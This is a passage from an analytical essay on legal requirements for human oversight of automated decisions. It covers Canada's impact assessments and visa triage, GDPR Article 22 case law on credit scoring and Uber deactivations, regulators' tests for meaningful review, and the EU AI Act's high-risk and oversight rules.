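These errors matter more because the requirements change sharply between Levels II and III. The 2023 text never requires a human to take a direct part in decisions at scores from 0 to 50 percent, but just above that it requires a human to decide every case. Even rounding can change the level, since a project with 86 points is at 50.9 percent, which is Level III if the tool rounds to the nearest whole number and Level II if it rounds down. A point or two in a questionnaire of this kind can't plausibly separate decisions that need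 a human from decisions that don't.

The jump between categories could be smaller, even though any rule with categories has boundaries and officials need to know what they must do. A department could, for example, have officers check a share of decisions that grows with the score. An error of two points would then change the number of checks slightly instead of adding or removing all of them.

The level also applies to the system as a whole, so two people whose cases go through the same software have the same level of protection, even if one is planning a holiday and the other hopes to see a dying parent. For oversight to differ between cases, the department has to build that into the process.

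### Visa triage: software approves, officers refuse

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has done this with a system for temporary resident visas, which people need for visits such as holidays and family events. The system sorts applications from abroad by complexity and can automatically approve the eligibility of some routine ones. The department's impact assessment rates the system Level II.

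Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) examined that assessment in *Is This Not Enough?*, together with a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. According to the assessment, the system never refuses an application; only officers do. When the system approves someone's eligibility, an officer still checks admissibility, meaning whether something such as a criminal record bars the person from entering Canada. The officer can also reconsider eligibility if something in the file casts doubt on it. An officer therefore makes the final decision on every application.

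The 2023 rule on human involvement would have allowed the department to let a Level II system refuse people too, but the department automated only favourable findings. Applicants lose nothing if the system wrongly approves them, but they may miss a wedding or a job if it wrongly refuses them. It therefore makes sense for officers to spend their time on the possible refusals.

The department relies on this design in its assessment. It rates the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the system only sorts applications, automates only positive findings and follows the relevant legislation. It also says officers don't see the triage rules or the system's analysis. This should reduce automation bias, since an officer can't defer to a score she never sees. But she also can't notice mistakes in the system's reasoning, so somebody else has to look for them.

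The peer review did some of that work, though mainly on the modelling. The model is a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of questions that a person can follow. The reviewers praised its transparency but suggested also trying more complex models, such as neural networks. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. The review paid much less attention to how officers, who make all the refusals, reach their decisions.

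A system that never refuses anyone can still affect who is refused. In an invented example, two groups each have 500 applicants, all of whom deserve a visa. The system approves the eligibility of 400 people in the first group but only 200 in the second, perhaps because people from the second group's country applied less often in the past. Officers examine the remaining 100 and 300 and wrongly refuse 5 percent of each, which is 5 people in the first group and 15 in the second. Human review of each refusal doesn't remove this difference, because it comes from how the system sorted the files. Each officer sees only one file at a time, so someone would have to compare the groups to notice it.

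The assessment describes processes for testing for bias but repeatedly notes that many supporting documents aren't public. According to Das and colleagues, it mentions testing for gender bias but doesn't substantially address nationality or financial means.

To learn how applicants experience the process, they also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and used software to group them by topic. They then read the posts in the three groups specific to temporary resident visas, about 5 percent of the collection. One user wrote about a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. His application was refused because, according to the refusal letter, his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his travel. The user asked other members whether that amount was "not enough".

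Das and colleagues draw three contrasts between the official documents and these accounts. The documents present the decision process as easy to interpret, but applicants have to guess from each other's results what the department wants. The documents describe uniform rules, while applicants suspect that their nationality or previous visas affect how the department treats them. And the assessment rates the impact as moderate and reversible, but long waits disrupt people's lives in ways a later approval can't undo. One pregnant woman, for example, wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. The department had already refused them once, and she feared a second refusal would hurt their future chances.

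These Reddit posts are useful evidence of what applicants worry about, but weak evidence about the triage system. Applicants who post on Reddit aren't typical, and those with a refusal or a long delay probably have more reason to post. Officers made the refusals, and the posts can't show whether the system caused a particular delay. The system may even have shortened waits for complicated cases by saving officers time on simple ones.

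A human decided on the transit visa, and the letter gave a reason, yet neither the applicant nor his friend could tell what would have been enough. Requiring a human to make each refusal does little for legitimacy when the human sends a standard paragraph.

### The assessments that nobody can see

The score can't control human oversight if a department doesn't complete the questionnaire, and outsiders can't check the score unless the department publishes it. By 2024, nearly half of the published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum.

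The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* assigned Level I, with 30 risk points, to a system that helps manage employment insurance work. One of its tasks is to identify cases where recalculating a claim wouldn't change anything. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* assigned Level II to a prototype assistant for clearing a backlog of federal pay cases. Both assessments used versions of the tool from before the 2025 update, so their points aren't directly comparable with the current maximum of 169.

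In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems across federal institutions. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found few completed impact assessments. They also cite a separate register of automated government tools, kept at Western University in Ontario, which lists public government assessments for only 4 percent of 303 tools.

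These numbers don't show that departments are breaking the rules on a large scale. Many of the systems may not need an assessment, because they predate the directive, are still in development or have nothing to do with administrative decisions. About 86 percent of the entries in the federal register are for tools that government employees use, such as translation and search. But a tool for staff can still fall under the directive if it helps an officer decide someone's case, and the register often doesn't give enough detail for an outsider to tell whether it does.

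The entries tend to describe what a system can do and how much time it saves, with much less about how staff learn to use it, how uncertain its results are, or what officers do with them. For example, the border agency's search tool flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry does not make clear whether a flag is advice or obliges the officer to search the traveller.

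The government calls this register an early version and is asking for feedback, so later versions may fill some of these gaps. The study covers only what departments wrote about their systems, and a department with a poor description may still have good oversight in practice.

Chinook, which the immigration department has used since 2018 to summarise visa files so that officers can work faster, doesn't appear in the register by name. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers sometimes rely on the summaries instead of reading the full applications, and that the refusals sound generic. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and doesn't make decisions. Under the guide, the directive could still apply, because it isn't limited to AI and includes systems that summarise a client's information for an officer. Chinook's age might exempt it, however, because a tool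 from 2018 needs an impact assessment only if the department has significantly modified it since.

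## European data protection law: when a decision counts as automated

Canada's directive can apply to a system even when an officer makes the final decision. By contrast, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds companies as well as public bodies, restricts only decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. An organisation can therefore keep a decision outside the article by giving a human a part in it, and much of the law here is about how large that part has to be.

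### The steps of Article 22

The article's full text appears in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the credit agency involved. It works as a series of questions:

1. Does the decision have legal effects for a person, or affect them in a similarly significant way? The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
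2. Does the decision rest solely on automated processing? This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.
3. If both answers are yes, does an exception apply? The organisation may go ahead only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.
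4. Does the organisation provide the safeguards? Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court reads the preamble as requiring the same rights where a law authorises the decision.
5. Does the decision use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership? If so, the organisation also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

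The CJEU treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. Brazil's equivalent right applies only when someone asks for a review.

Under European data protection law, the effect on the person matters only as a threshold. If refusing a car loan and refusing a mortgage are both significant enough, the same rules apply to both, whereas Canada sorts decisions into four levels by their effect. Transparency doesn't relax the rules. A lender that publishes a simple points formula still needs an exception if nobody looks at the applications.

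An organisation therefore has two lawful ways to make a significant decision with software. It can have a human take a real part in every case, which keeps the decision outside Article 22, or it can automate the decision fully under an exception and have a human intervene when someone asks.

### The clerk who clicks "confirm"

Suppose two lenders use the same software. Northbank's system sends out refusals on its own. At Southbank, a clerk clicks "confirm" on each refusal without ever opening a file.

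If the clerk's click counts as human involvement, Southbank doesn't need an exception, and it doesn't have to offer its applicants human intervention or meet the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of automated decisions. Southbank only has to pay one salary to avoid these requirements, and its applicants get the same refusals as Northbank's with fewer rights.

European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they last revised in 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish authority (AEPD), quotes them. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies a computer's profiles without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. The involvement must be meaningful, so the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must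 consider all the relevant data.

This is probably the only reading under which the article has much practical effect. But it replaces the question of whether a human took part, which anyone could answer, with one about workloads, training and office politics. The organisation holds nearly all the evidence on those.

### The Uber drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to weigh such evidence in a case involving Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. This cost the drivers a large part of their income. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody from the company contacted them personally or heard their side. Uber argued that its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud.

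The court wasn't persuaded. Uber hadn't shown that this work was much more than a symbolic act. Nor was there any example or figure for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* both report that the drivers won on this point. (WageIndicator ends its summary with the opposite result, which is hard to square with the reasoning it describes.)

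Uber's reviewers had a job title and an office, but Uber had no record of them doing anything that could have changed the outcome. An organisation that relies on its reviewers should therefore log what they looked at and how often they disagreed with the system. The court's interest in conversations with drivers also suggests that a review may need to include the affected person's own account, which would help reduce errors and make the decision more legitimate.

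On the same day, the court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing platform, which gave its drivers "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles". The court rejected both platforms' argument that disclosing information about fraud allegations would undermine their security and expose trade secrets, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for automated decisions that included deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*. CNIL, the French authority, had worked with the Dutch one on the case.

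### When the score is the decision

Uber ran both the software and the review team. In consumer credit, one company often calculates the score and another decides on the loan, so each can say the other is responsible for the decision.

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, which predicts how likely people are to pay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

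If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would be left without an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one, because it would have made no automated decision. The lender might owe her one but couldn't provide it, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

In December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The German court doubted that the relevant German law qualified as one, because it regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies create them. The CJEU left that question for the German court to decide, according to its press release *The General Data Protection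 Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the factual finding about how banks behave. The same credit score can therefore count as a decision when the bank receiving it follows it, but only as information when the bank weighs it against other factors, and the credit agency may not know which the bank does.

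The judgment also sets no percentage at which a score starts to determine the result. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be clicking "refuse" without looking, or they may be checking each application carefully and finding that 97 applicants can't afford the loan. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it can't show which is happening without the kind of records that Uber failed to produce.

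In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, the Dutch government interprets the judgment to mean that a determining score counts as the decision even if a human makes the final choice. This seems right where the human mostly follows the score. But if the human's review is meaningful, it's difficult to see how the score could still be determining, so testing whether the score is determining and testing whether the review is meaningful should usually give the same answer.

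The issue matters to governments because they use risk scores to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advises that automated selection is acceptable without a specific law if meaningful human intervention comes before any consequences for the person. The agency using the system must also investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and reassess it periodically. The Canadian visa example shows why this last condition matters.

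### A right to an explanation

The right to human intervention is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to say to the human. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with this problem. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough.

The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, which included a score, suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

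An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the result. The CJEU ruled instead that CK has a right to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

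The Court links the explanation directly to human review. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

Trade secrets don't automatically defeat the right. If an agency believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or someone else's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The applicant gets explainability, and a public body gets at least some of what it needs for an audit. This seems sensible, since most applicants couldn't do much with the formula. But in CK's case the explanation didn't match the actual profiling, and a person who receives a clear but false explanation may never suspect that an audit is needed.

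The Austrian court didn't ask whether losing a €10 contract was significant enough for Article 22, so the judgment leaves unclear how significant an effect must be. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority has since drafted guidelines on the content, timing and presentation of explanations and opened them for comment in April 2026.

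### How regulators test for a meaningful human

The AEPD suggests judging a person's part in a decision by their authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

A person has authority if changing the outcome is part of their job. In the Spanish data protection authority's example, a prisoner applies for parole and the file includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. A prison officer has to carry out the judge's decision but can change neither the decision nor the prediction, so the officer's involvement doesn't count.

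A reviewer can also lack authority in practice for ordinary reasons. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a manager who gets an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person. But nobody has shown the manager how to make changes in the system.

A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the software. A reviewer who disputes an automated diagnosis needs the relevant medical training and some idea of where the system tends to go wrong. The Dutch draft suggests that specialists in each could review decisions together, since one person may not be able to know both well enough.

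Capacity means having the time, tools and information to review a decision. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or about 21 pages a minute. The review must also be possible before the harm occurs. If a system stops a passenger from boarding a flight, even an excellent reviewer can't prevent the harm if they start work the next morning.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer cannot consider anything beyond the algorithm's data. For example, an algorithm may flag an enormous amount of money as fraud when a human would recognise a misplaced comma. It may also draw the wrong conclusion when someone leaves their address blank because it is protected.

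Independence and diligence are harder to assess from outside. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, or limit how many results they can dispute. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records. Staff had the formal power to stop a wrong debt notice, but management set targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

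The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The technology heading covers how a screen can influence a competent and independent reviewer, which the Spanish tests mostly leave out. For example, a risk score in red suggests guilt, and whatever the reviewer sees first tends to anchor their judgement.

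The March draft also proposes ways to check whether reviewers make a difference:

- Reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, and the organisation compares the two.
- The organisation plants wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice.
- It mixes in random people whom the algorithm didn't select, so that reviewers can't assume everyone in front of them is a risk.
- It tracks how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, as a starting point for further investigation.

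The planted errors are especially useful because they give a direct estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. Agreement rates can't provide this, as the bank example shows. But the Dutch authority warns that close monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm openly.

None of these tests has a fixed threshold. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, the Dutch draft says it isn't a checklist, and organisations that responded to the consultation wanted to know whether the guidance would have regulatory force. Some also described algorithms as virtually impossible to follow. If a particular system is that hard to follow, better training won't make its reviewers competent, and the organisation may have to choose a simpler model or rely on an exception.

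### Risk enters through the word "meaningful"

Article 22 either applies to a decision or does not, depending on human involvement, but regulators can consider the stakes when judging whether that involvement is enough. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, says there is no ideal review time and that a decision with milder consequences may need less time. A two-minute review might therefore be meaningful for a small overdraft but not for a mortgage.

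When operators depend heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were acting alone and to apply effective oversight. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, although the EDPS says its report doesn't offer a legal interpretation.

In May 2026 the same body published a more practical document, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which ties oversight to risk explicitly. High-risk processing needs more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight, while lower risk may justify a lighter approach. The checklist suggests, among other things:

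- independent checks by more than one person where a decision has legal effects or a high impact on rights
- a maximum workload for each shift
- the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- audits of a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10 percent, that include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

These measures strengthen oversight in different ways. A second reviewer makes the check more thorough, and the power to halt the system lets a reviewer protect people whose files they haven't seen. But except for the second reviewer, the checklist mostly doesn't specify the level of risk at which each measure becomes necessary, so an institution could adopt the easy measures for a dangerous system and still describe its oversight as proportionate.

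The checklist is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions, so it doesn't bind a bank or a ride-hailing company, and the EDPS says it isn't a formal test of compliance. It also doesn't settle when data protection law or the AI Act requires a human. The AI Act has its own oversight rule for high-risk systems, in Article 14. One of the checklist's warnings does apply much more widely. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful results, the institution should fix it before putting it into use.

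### One credit refusal

Suppose a nurse applies to a bank for a €6,000 loan to replace her car. A credit agency gives her a score of 38 out of 100, and the bank normally requires 50. The agency's records list a phone bill as unpaid, but she paid it in the spring and has attached the receipt to her application.

A loan officer with ten years' experience handles the file. He has 140 applications to review in a seven-hour day, or three minutes each. His screen shows the score in red, without the factors behind it, and the receipt is in a separate folder. He may approve an applicant who scores below 50 if a manager signs. If that borrower later misses payments, it appears in the officer's annual appraisal, but nobody counts the applicants he turns away who would have repaid. He clicks "refuse" without opening the folder.

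He has formal authority and knows a lot about lending, but he doesn't know what produced the score, has little time to find out, and has a personal reason to follow it. The guidelines also require him to consider all the relevant data, and he hasn't. The refusal probably counts as solely automated despite his ten years of experience.

The bank then needs an exception, most likely that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract, and must offer the nurse human intervention. She is also entitled to an explanation. If the bank tells her that she would have scored 58 without the unpaid bill, she knows to send the receipt again, and a different employee can correct the mistake. If the bank nearly always follows the agency's scores, the agency's scoring needs an exception too.

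Now suppose the bank gives the officer fifteen minutes for each applicant who scores between 30 and 60. He reads the applicant's documents before he sees the score, and he can approve loans of this size without anyone else's approval. His performance review covers wrongful refusals as well as bad loans. He would very likely find the receipt, and his decision would probably fall outside Article 22.

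This is better for the nurse, but if the officer reads everything and still wrongly refuses her, she can't use Article 22 to demand that another human look at the case, because a human has already taken a meaningful part in the decision. She can still ask the agency to correct its data. Article 22 thus lets a real review before the decision replace a right to review afterwards. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch the machine's errors, but not if people should be able to contest a serious decision whoever made it.

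### The British alternative

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the UK version of Article 22. The Act keeps the general restriction for significant decisions that use sensitive data. Organisations may automate most other significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

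There is a decent case for this approach. A general prohibition gives organisations a reason to hire people like Southbank's clerk, because they don't need to find an exception if human involvement appears meaningful. If the law permits automation, a company has less need to pretend, and its staff can spend their time on the people who object. The change may also make little practical difference to many consumer loans, because a lender in the EU can often argue that the decision is necessary for a contract. It matters more where there is no contract, such as when a charity uses software to choose who receives a hardship payment.

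The argument against it is that individuals must do more of the work, which brings back the weaknesses of review on request. Privacy International warned that an earlier British reform bill would probably strip workers of the kinds of protection that the Amsterdam court upheld. Companies also still have an incentive to use a token human and claim that the involvement was meaningful, because the British safeguards, including explanations and appeals, apply only where no human was meaningfully involved.

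The Act's distinction between sensitive and other personal data is also a poor guide to how serious a decision is. A gym that uses a health questionnaire to refuse someone membership handles sensitive data. A platform that ends a driver's livelihood by removing them for suspected fraud may need only trip records and payment data.

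## The EU AI Act: oversight "commensurate with the risks"

Real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the system involved can still be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of draft European Commission guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it can't change the purpose or area the system is meant for. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, among other things.

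The Act sets the level of oversight in two stages. It first classifies a system as high-risk or not. If the system is high-risk, Article 14 requires human oversight, and the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Article 14 does not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What makes a system high-risk

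The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring. The other three, in descending order, are high-risk systems, limited-risk systems (subject mainly to transparency duties) and everything else.

The Act classes a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is AI in products that already need a safety assessment by an outside body. The second, which matters more for decisions about people, is AI put to a use listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, credit scoring, policing or asylum. The software that scored the nurse in the earlier loan example would therefore be high-risk.

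Canadian departments work out a system's level by answering a questionnaire, but EU lawmakers made most of that judgement in advance when they wrote the list. A company can't leave the class by earning points for good record-keeping. But the list is coarse, so small loans and mortgages get the same classification, as they do under the GDPR, and only the second stage can distinguish them.

The list also covers only AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A program that just applies a written income limit would probably not be covered, however serious the result for the family. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns that developers might use this definition to relabel AI as ordinary software. For example, some might exclude systems that use logistic regression, a common statistical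 method for estimating probabilities. Such systems can still discriminate, so the agency wants authorities to read the definition broadly.

The provider, usually the company that develops and sells a system, is the first to judge its risk class. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and sales materials. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would stop a provider from avoiding the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its advertising.

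### The exemption for minor tasks

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds, and one is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already done.
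- It looks for patterns in past decisions, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is high-risk whatever its task. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request.

An exemption makes sense because, without one, a program that renames files in a benefits office might need the same safeguards as one that scores claimants. But "preparatory" could describe almost anything that happens before a decision.

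FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025 about systems in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Some thought the exemption covered their system, and people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about its risk class. Because these were interviews rather than a survey, and many interviewees were still waiting for guidance, we can't use them to estimate how many systems will be exempted.

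The agency is mainly worried that a tool can influence a decision even when its task looks preparatory. Its example is software that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help establish which country they come from. If the software is wrong and staff don't correct it, the person could lose their right to asylum.

FRA therefore wants Article 6(3) read narrowly, and wants the Commission to delete grounds from the list if providers interpret them too broadly. The draft guidelines seem to partly meet this request. According to Freshfields, another law firm, they let a component of a larger system stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

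Outsiders may find it hard to learn how providers use the exemption. FRA hoped that public registration would give an overview, though it noted that the Act limits this transparency for policing, migration, asylum and border control. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the 2026 amendments then reduced what providers must register when they rely on the exemption. This weakens one of the few ways for outsiders to notice when a provider has wrongly exempted its own product.

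### One tool for asylum files, outside and inside the class

A hypothetical asylum office receives 1,000 applications a month and buys a tool to sort the files. The tool labels each document as a passport copy, a medical report or a personal statement, and puts it in the right folder. A caseworker then reads everything and decides each case.

Freshfields gives classifying documents into predefined categories as an example of a narrow procedural task, so the provider could probably claim the exemption, and Article 14 would not apply. The tool could still do some harm, for instance by filing a medical report about torture injuries as a duplicate passport scan, but a caseworker who opens every folder would probably find the report.

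The provider now adds a feature that uses nationality, age and travel route to predict which applications are likely to fail, and sends those to a fast track with a shorter interview. This is almost certainly profiling, so the exemption no longer applies, even though a caseworker still decides every case. The provider must make effective human oversight possible, and the office must have people who can carry it out.

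FRA's language software falls between these two versions. Suppose the tool analyses 500 recordings a month and gets the country of origin wrong in 20 of them. If staff notice half of the mistakes, 10 people a month have the wrong country in their file. Guessing where someone comes from is arguably profiling, which would make the tool high-risk. But if the provider calls the task preparatory and nobody objects, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to be able to find those 20 mistakes.

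The main weakness of the exemption is that it removes the rule requiring the provider to equip a human to check a preparatory tool's work. Such a tool is harmless largely because a competent human checks its work afterwards.

The office can also move the tool into the high-risk class without the provider doing anything. If it buys the simple document sorter, then uses the labels to decide who gets a short interview, it has changed the intended purpose. According to the draft guidelines, an organisation that does this can take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. An office manager who sees the change as a new way to organise the week's interviews may not realise that it has legal consequences.

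### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out five abilities that a high-risk system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the fast-track tool, they might look like this:

1. Overseers understand what the system can and can't do, and can spot when something is going wrong. An officer knows, for example, that the tool has seen few applications from Eritrea and is unreliable for them.
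2. They remain aware of automation bias.
3. They can interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 might mean that 70 percent of similar past applications failed, which is different from a 70 percent chance that this applicant is lying.
4. They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The officer can move an applicant to a full interview.
5. They can intervene or stop the system safely. If the tool starts sending every Eritrean to the fast track, someone can switch it off and the files go into the ordinary queue.

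The list covers the overseer's power and knowledge in detail, but it doesn't specify what share of cases they must review, how long they must spend on each, or whether they must review a decision before it takes effect. Those requirements depend on what is commensurate with the risks. An officer can also be aware of automation bias and still follow the score, particularly when they have many files left and little time.

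The list also does not require anyone to approve each decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, the abilities to override and stop a system are corrective, so a high-risk system can run by default while a person watches. Canada's directive goes further at its upper levels and requires a human to make the final decision.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide that fills this gap. For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a human validate each action, even when there are many. It is reluctant to accept "human on the loop", which it defines as review after the system has acted, because some effects on rights are hard to reverse. In its example of a system that proposes amounts of social aid, an official reviews each application and sets the final amount.

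This seems right for social aid, where nobody needs an answer within a minute. It works less well for the guide's other example, an insulin pump whose doses a doctor must validate before the patient takes them. A patient about to eat dinner may not be able to wait for a doctor to approve the dose. The higher stakes could justify having the doctor less involved in each dose and more involved in setting safe limits beforehand, so more risk doesn't always call for a human in the loop.

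Article 14 also allows some trade-off with other safeguards. Oversight should deal in particular with risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, which include good data, record-keeping, transparency and accuracy. A more accurate system may therefore leave its overseers less to do. But transparency isn't one of the three factors that determine the oversight measures, and a high-risk system must be designed for human oversight however transparent it is. The Act thus sets the kind of minimum that Wimmer and Doneda's proposal seemed to need. That minimum is low, because the Act guarantees that a person can intervene in a system but not that anyone checks its decisions.

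### Who does what

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the fast-track tool, the provider would supply the screen, the override function and the instructions. The asylum office would choose and train the officers and give them time. According to AESIA, the deployer decides how much autonomy the system has, and the provider makes that level technically possible.

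The provider has to plan for offices it may know little about. Its instructions might say that an officer should check every fast-track placement. That is reasonable advice for an office with thirty officers, but useless for an office with two, which may end up spending only ten seconds on each check even though its system is compliant on paper.

An assessment under Article 27 could reveal this problem. Under the 2024 text, certain deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies and companies that use credit scoring, must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how human oversight will work, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. Deployers of AI in critical infrastructure are exempt.

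If the smaller office did its assessment honestly, it would have to explain how two officers will check several hundred placements a month. But unlike the Canadian questionnaire, the assessment doesn't produce a level that comes with a fixed amount of human involvement. The office describes the risks and its oversight, and somebody still has to judge whether that oversight is enough for those risks.

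Organisations also have little practice in assessing risks to fundamental rights. None of the providers and deployers FRA interviewed did so in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also investigated bias. The duty to assess fundamental rights risks did not apply at the time. FRA was helping the Commission's AI Office prepare a template.

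### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, in which a system compares someone's face or other bodily features with a database to find out who they are. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The value of the second person depends heavily on whether the two people check "separately". If a system proposes 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and each checker catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, a single checker leaves 40. If two checkers work independently and both must confirm a match, only 16 wrong matches remain (100 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the second checker sees the first one's approval and simply agrees, 40 remain, and the office pays for a second check that catches no more errors.

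In practice the result would probably be somewhere in between, because two careful people can look at the same blurred photograph of a lookalike and make the same mistake, even if a rule requires them to work in separate rooms.

A second check also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 900 correct matches, one checker alone would reject 45, but if two checkers must both confirm a match, about 88 would be rejected. If the police were using the system, some of the rejected matches would be suspects they were looking for.

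The requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 gives no other ground for the exemption, and the Act's preamble adds only a reference to the "specificities" of these areas. The practical reasons are presumably speed and staffing, since a small border post may have one trained officer on duty at night, and police looking for a missing child may not want to wait for a second opinion. The lost matches could be another reason.

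The objection is that these are the areas where a wrong match can do the most damage. A shop that wrongly identifies a customer as a known thief may humiliate her by throwing her out, but a wrong match by the police or an asylum office can lead to an arrest or a refusal of protection. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page describes the people concerned as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on what the authorities do. Yet the asylum office may be excused from having two people confirm the match, which the shop must always do.

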